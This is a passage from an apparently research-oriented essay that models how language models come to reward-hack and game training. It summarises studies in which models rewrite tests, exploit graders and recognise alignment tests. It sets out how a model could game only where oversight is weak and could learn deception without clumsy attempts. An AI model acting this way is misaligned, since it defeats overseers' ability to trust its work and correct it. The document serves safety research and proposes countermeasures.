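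But the gradient doesn't point along the detour. The slope of J in the s direction is 0.8g, which is zero when g is zero, so reward doesn't build skill in a model that never games. Random drift might change s a little, but it is very unlikely to produce a complicated skill, so the skill has to come from something else.

If a model can learn to game well only through practice, a model that never games cannot cross the valley. For a model that games occasionally, the outcome depends on whether it gets better at gaming before it stops. Suppose g = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for some score z, so that g can become tiny but never reaches zero. The slope of J is g(1 − g)(0.8s − 0.5) in the z direction and 0.8g in the s direction. So while s is below 0.625, training makes gaming both rarer and more skilled. If g is small and the step size for s is κ times the step size for z, ln g falls by about 0.195/κ before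 s reaches 0.625.

With equal step sizes, a model that starts by gaming in 1% of episodes still games in about 0.8% of them when gaming begins to increase its reward, and the share rises from then on. If κ is 1/50, the share falls below one in a million before it starts to rise. With exact gradients and small steps, even this model would eventually become a skilled gamer, because its reward never falls along the way. In a real run, though, it would probably stop sampling the behaviour.

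Real models can also have the skill to exploit tests without much tendency to use it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned language models on examples of 13 ways to exploit faulty tests of computer code, then tried them on 13 other kinds of faulty test. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the tests, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

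Experiments like this one measure reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the grader to earn reward without doing the intended task. A model can do that out of habit, without knowing it is in training, so a reward hacker need not be a training gamer, let alone a schemer. A model that recognises a test can still work honestly, so recognising one doesn't make it any of the three. Reward hacking is good evidence of how a model's skill at exploiting graders and its tendency to do so grow, but it is weak evidence of the model's motive.

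### Two models that gamed badly first

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) observed two small language models go through something much like the valley. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on medium and hard programming problems. They gave the models access to the function that tested their code, but did not suggest changing the function. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and passing every test earned another 3.

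For about the first ten steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own code failed the new tests. They then rewrote tests less often and mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25. After that they returned to rewriting, now with tests that any code would pass, and this soon became their main strategy. Wu and Tang saw the same three phases with all five random seeds for each model.

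Clumsy gaming earned little reward and the models largely gave it up, as the blocking argument predicts, but they were gaming skilfully soon afterwards. Wu and Tang suggest that the models learned what passing code looks like from their honest attempts. Alternatively, a few rewrites may have worked by chance and been amplified by training. The successful rewrite was also simpler than the failed one, so the models may not have needed much skill to find it. Deceiving a careful human reviewer would presumably take more skill.

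The reward for honest work strongly affected whether the models went back to rewriting. Phi kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never went back, while Llama solved fewer and returned to rewriting. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update. The lower they set the limit, the sooner both models returned to rewriting.

In the skill-and-tendency model, if honest work earns a reward of h instead of 0.7, gaming earns more than honest work once skill s exceeds (h − 0.2)/0.8. At h = 0.3, a skill of 0.125 is enough, and if h is 0.2 or less, there is no valley. A model that faces tasks far beyond its ability loses little reward by gaming badly, so developers who rely on a valley have to give it tasks it can mostly solve.

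A model's starting rate of gaming poorly predicts its later gaming. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems with built-in loopholes, using two sizes of Qwen 3 and 33 combinations of training settings. It recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Putting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, and sampling more attempts per problem made it happen earlier.

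Deng and colleagues then fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict runs with new settings. Its predictions of the timing of hacking were typically off by about 11%. They also used it to find an order of problems that let a model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over. The models all faced the same loopholes, so changing the order of the problems can by itself delay hacking considerably. The delay is useful if training ends before hacking takes over, but it doesn't remove the loopholes.

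### Skill from honest work

A reply in the thread about the incompetent manipulator describes how a model could learn to deceive people without practising deception. It uses Alex, Cotra's imagined model, and assumes that Alex already plans how to earn reward. Useful tasks teach Alex how its training works, how people think and how to talk to them persuasively, for example when it clears up a misunderstanding of a difficult scientific subject. Now and then, while planning, Alex considers deceiving its reviewers, correctly concludes that it isn't skilled enough, and rejects the idea as too risky. Later, when Alex understands people better, it concludes that deception will work, tries it and earns more reward.

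In the model, honest tasks raise s while g stays at zero, and g rises only after s passes 0.625. Alex does its clumsy gaming in thought, where it loses no reward. Training doesn't need to reinforce gaming before the switch, because one unchanged rule, to deceive when deception earns more reward, produces honest behaviour at low skill and deception at high skill.

Alex does have to judge its own skill fairly well. Suppose that in each episode it estimates s with a normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1, and games whenever the estimate is above 0.625. It will then sometimes game too early, and a valley reappears. But the valley is only about 0.014 deep, compared with 0.078 when g and s rise together, because Alex rarely overestimates itself by much. Xu's model that answers "cat" to everything is an extreme case of poor judgement, since it games at once based on a bad theory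 of what earns reward.

The larger gap in the story is that Alex is a training gamer from the beginning, since it works honestly only because it wants reward. The reply explains how a training gamer could start deceiving without a clumsy stage, but not how an honest model would come to want reward. The commenter acknowledged this and was unsure what to expect. A model that has learned to prefer situations like those that earned it reward may not extend this preference to deception, which it has never tried.

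Some evidence suggests that models learn about their graders separately from exploiting them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses direct probes to score how well a model understands its evaluator and how to exploit it. In the paper's coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models with a measurable score. At 7 to 8 billion weights, the instruction-tuned version of each model scored higher than the base version. For Llama 3, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.82. The paper interprets this as instruction tuning strengthening the understanding while safety behaviour partly limits its use, which corresponds to a high s and a low g in the skill-and-tendency model.

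A model with memory can also gain skill without any change to its weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that played ten games of Wordle in a row, kept notes between games, and had a hidden way to see the solution. They often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the hack. Once a model had used the hack, it almost always used it again. If early games count for little in the final reward, a model could practise in them, and its clumsy attempts would barely affect training.

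Developers can hardly close this route by withholding the skills, since a model's usefulness depends largely on understanding people and explaining things well. The commenter suggested supervising the model's reasoning or examining its internals to find the stage at which it considers deception and rejects it only because it would fail. That would at least warn developers before g starts to rise.

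Oversight that also catches skilled gaming would do more, because it removes the reason to switch. If reviewers catch a share c of even perfectly skilled gaming, and a caught attempt earns nothing, then skilled gaming earns 1 − c on average. This is less than the 0.7 for honest work once c is above 0.3. If a caught attempt earns −1, c only has to be above 0.15. Skilled gaming then no longer earns more than honest work, so it doesn't matter whether there is a detour around the valley. Weaker oversight still helps a little. At c = 0.2 with no further penalty, gaming earns more than honest work only if s is above about 0.84. But reviewers are, by definition, worst at catching skilled gaming.

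### Knowledge from earlier training

Text about training and testing can give a model some of the skill before reinforcement learning starts. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran an experiment that gave models this head start. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the experiment and repeat it with openly available models at the UK AI Security Institute. In one version, the prompt describes ways to cheat the tests on coding tasks. In another, the model first trains on invented articles and blog posts that describe these cheats. In both, the model then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats work.

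Anthropic's models learned to cheat and then also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for instance by sabotaging work. However, Yudelson and Ivanov mention in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover the cheats without help. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens once a model knows how to cheat, and much less about how it would discover the cheats by itself.

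In the replication, Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on about 70,000 invented documents. The models learned about the cheats but were mostly no more inclined to use them unless the prompt mildly encouraged it. After reinforcement learning, both Olmo models cheated regularly in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. Because of a configuration mistake, the prompt in a further set of runs described the cheats again and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in these runs.

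The Olmo runs follow the detour closely. Documents raised s with little effect on g, and reward then raised g. The GPT-OSS runs show that knowledge isn't always enough, since a model also has to try the behaviour before reward can reinforce it. Golechha and colleagues had to encourage exploration to get any cheating in the runs without hints.

Misbehaviour beyond reward hacking was uneven. The run with the most of it trained an Olmo model using both the documents and the prompt. That model framed a colleague in 71% of trials of one test, but its average misbehaviour rate across six kinds of test was 14.8%. Reward hacking can't be the whole cause, because training on the documents alone had already increased misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning.

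Examples of cheating may have a stronger effect than descriptions of it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that a very small proportion of cheating demonstrations in supervised training was enough to make models hack during reinforcement learning, where they otherwise stayed honest. Demonstrations can raise g and s together without passing through the valley, because supervised training doesn't depend on reward.

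Some models learn to hack without documents or demonstrations. Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning on a wide range of coding tasks with loopholes, and both GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 found their first hacks fairly easily, helped by a curriculum that encouraged exploration. The same GPT-OSS model failed to learn hacking from documents in the other experiment, so the difference probably comes from the tasks and the training settings. But the EleutherAI researchers found that Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

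To close this route, developers could remove cheating examples from supervised data, which looks worthwhile if even a small amount matters. Removing all knowledge of how graders work is much less realistic, because a capable programmer can find a loophole in a test by reading it, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models had no special instruction in hacking. Fixing the loopholes is more reliable where developers can find them.

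### Gaming only where it works

A model with middling skill may still game some tasks very well. Suppose s varies evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. A model that games everywhere earns 0.6 on average, less than the 0.7 for honest work. If it games only on tasks where s is above 0.625 and works honestly on the rest, it earns about 0.756. It could start with the task it games best and add the others in order of skill, and its reward would rise until it reached tasks where honest work earns more.

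In some of Yudelson and Ivanov's runs, GPT-OSS was selective in a related way, cheating only after it had tried to solve a problem honestly and failed. Cheating at that point puts little reward at risk, because the honest attempt was about to earn nothing.

Selective gaming also weakens the penalties from random strong supervision. In the earlier example, strong supervisors graded 5% of episodes, so the penalty for gaming had to be more than 19 times the gain. Suppose the model recognises four out of five of these episodes and behaves honestly in them. It then games under a strong supervisor in only 1% of all episodes and under a weak one in 95%, so the penalty has to be more than 95 times the gain.

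How well a model recognises oversight therefore matters, and this ability can grow in training with little successful cheating. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines part of o3's training, before any safety training. This part included no alignment tasks. Over its course, the share of samples in which the model recognised an alignment test in its written reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%, measured on alignment tests from joint work with Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming. The observed rate of successful reward hacking across all training environments stayed very low during this period.

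This may be the clearest case of part of the skill growing while g stays near zero. But a low rate of successful hacking doesn't rule out many failed attempts, which are what clumsy gaming consists of. OpenAI also separates recognising a test from gaming it. In many of the alignment tests, the model reasoned at length about grading and oversight, then misbehaved anyway. In one, it reasoned increasingly about oversight during training, but its rate of misbehaviour ended about where it started.

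The increase depended on what the model stood to gain. In another test, reasoning about evaluation rose significantly over training when the prompt said that a high score would block the model's deployment, but not when it said that a low score would. On ordinary capability tests, the model never identified an alignment evaluation, though its broader reasoning about grading and oversight increased there too.

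Developers can block selective gaming by making strong and weak supervision look the same to the model. For example, they can choose which episodes to review carefully only after the model has finished them, so that the episodes contain no clues about the choice. The penalty then depends on the full 5% again. This doesn't help with tasks that every supervisor grades inaccurately, because the model can learn which kinds of task those are.

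### A new motive for the same behaviour

An honest model could also become a training gamer without changing its behavior. If it already does what earns the most reward, it can start doing so for the sake of the reward and earn as much as before. Its g would still be 0, because g counts only attempts to earn reward by means other than honest work.

One way to think about such changes is Alex Mallen's behavioral selection model, which treats training as selection among cognitive patterns, meaning pieces of motivation or reasoning that drive behaviour. Selection favours patterns that lead to actions that make training keep them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes three kinds of pattern that could do about equally well. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something close to it such as deployment, for its own sake. Schemers want what they could achieve with influence after deployment.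 Kludges are bundles of narrower motives, such as pleasing the user or passing the visible tests, that add up to the rewarded behaviour.

Honest motives can do as well as training gaming only if honest work earns the most reward. Where cheating earns more reward, selection favours patterns that cheat. If a new motive earns the same reward as the old one, the path between them is flat, so there is no valley to block the change but also no slope to drive it.

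Something other than reward must then determine which motive the model ends up with. Redwood Research suggests that training may favour one goal that applies everywhere, because it is reinforced in more situations. This would favour both fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. But a schemer must also reason that reward is only a means to a long-term goal. If that reasoning never affects what the model does in training, it might disappear and leave a model that wants reward for its own sake. The behavioral selection model leaves out a model's own reflection on its motives, which could matter more than any of these factors.

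A toy calculation shows how much the variety of training tasks could matter. Let p be the small share of attempts in which a model reasons about reward, and let these attempts have an advantage a over attempts that rely on habits specific to one environment. If each step trains on N environments and reasoning about reward carries over fully between them, p grows by about aNp² per step. It rises sharply after roughly 1/(aNp₀) steps, where p₀ is its starting value. If the specific habits catch up after T steps, p rises sharply before then only if N is greater than 1/(aTp₀).

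With a = 0.01 and T = 10,000, a model that reasons about reward in one attempt in 1,000 needs more than 10 environments, and one that does so in one attempt in 10,000 needs more than 100. Simulations in which environments differ and habits partly carry over between them also suggest that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it prevails.

But the calculation assumes that reasoning about reward increases reward from the beginning. If the reasoning is clumsy at first, a is negative, and more environments suppress it faster. The toy model therefore describes what happens when there is no valley, and can't show that a model would get past one. It is also unclear how far reward-seeking carries over to new environments in practice. Yudelson and Ivanov deliberately trained models on varied loopholes. The models hacked more in some new environments, but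 often tried one exploit and gave up. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of tricks, with little general drive to seek reward. They found almost no misbehaviour beyond hacking.

The training of o3 gives the best evidence so far that a model can come to care more about what graders want. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on two sets of invented documents, one for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, the reverse was true. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

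| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader changed the early checkpoint's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late one's by 78. If this is the same stretch of training in which the rate of successful hacking stayed very low, the model became much more sensitive to the grader without gaining much reward from cheating. That fits either a change of motive along a path where the loss stays flat, or training that selected for attention to the grader because it also helps with honest tasks.

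A newer model shows signs of the second explanation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on Claude Fable 5, whose internal representations increasingly distinguished more hackable tasks from less hackable ones as training went on. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training, so keeping track of the grader seems to have been useful to it.

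None of these results identifies a schemer. The method of Højmark and colleagues measures whether beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, and a model that wants reward for its own sake would respond the same way as one that wants it as a means to power. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines the late o3 checkpoint more closely. The model had to output a number, and a hint in the prompt suggested that the grader rewarded the opposite of what the instructions asked for. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It sometimes did so even when told that this was misaligned or that nearly every response would be audited.

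One commenter on the post argued that a patient schemer would presumably not give itself away for so little. Another replied that the model sometimes dismissed the threat of review as a bluff and could reasonably expect no serious retraining over such a small offence. The post concludes that nobody can currently tell whether this checkpoint wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. The checkpoint's behaviour does count against one simple version of the waiting story, in which a model stays honest until it is confident that nobody will catch it.

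Reward alone can't block this route, because the old and new motives lead to the same reward. Developers could add tasks where the grader's preferences differ from theirs, correct the grader on those tasks and train again. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would remove reward-seeking from a skilled model, because it could anticipate what the corrected grader rewards. Catching skilled cheating removes the extra reward a reward-seeker could get over an honest model, but a model that does honest work to get reward would lose none.

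Developers can look for situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour. Redwood Research describes keeping some high-quality oversight out of training, so that it can reveal reward hacking that training has not taught the model to avoid. It also describes "honest tests", which truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting. A model that cares only about reward in the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A schemer has good reason to decline, but so does a model that doesn't believe the offer. Redwood Research warns that training against visible signs of reward-seeking may leave a model whose motives are harder to detect.
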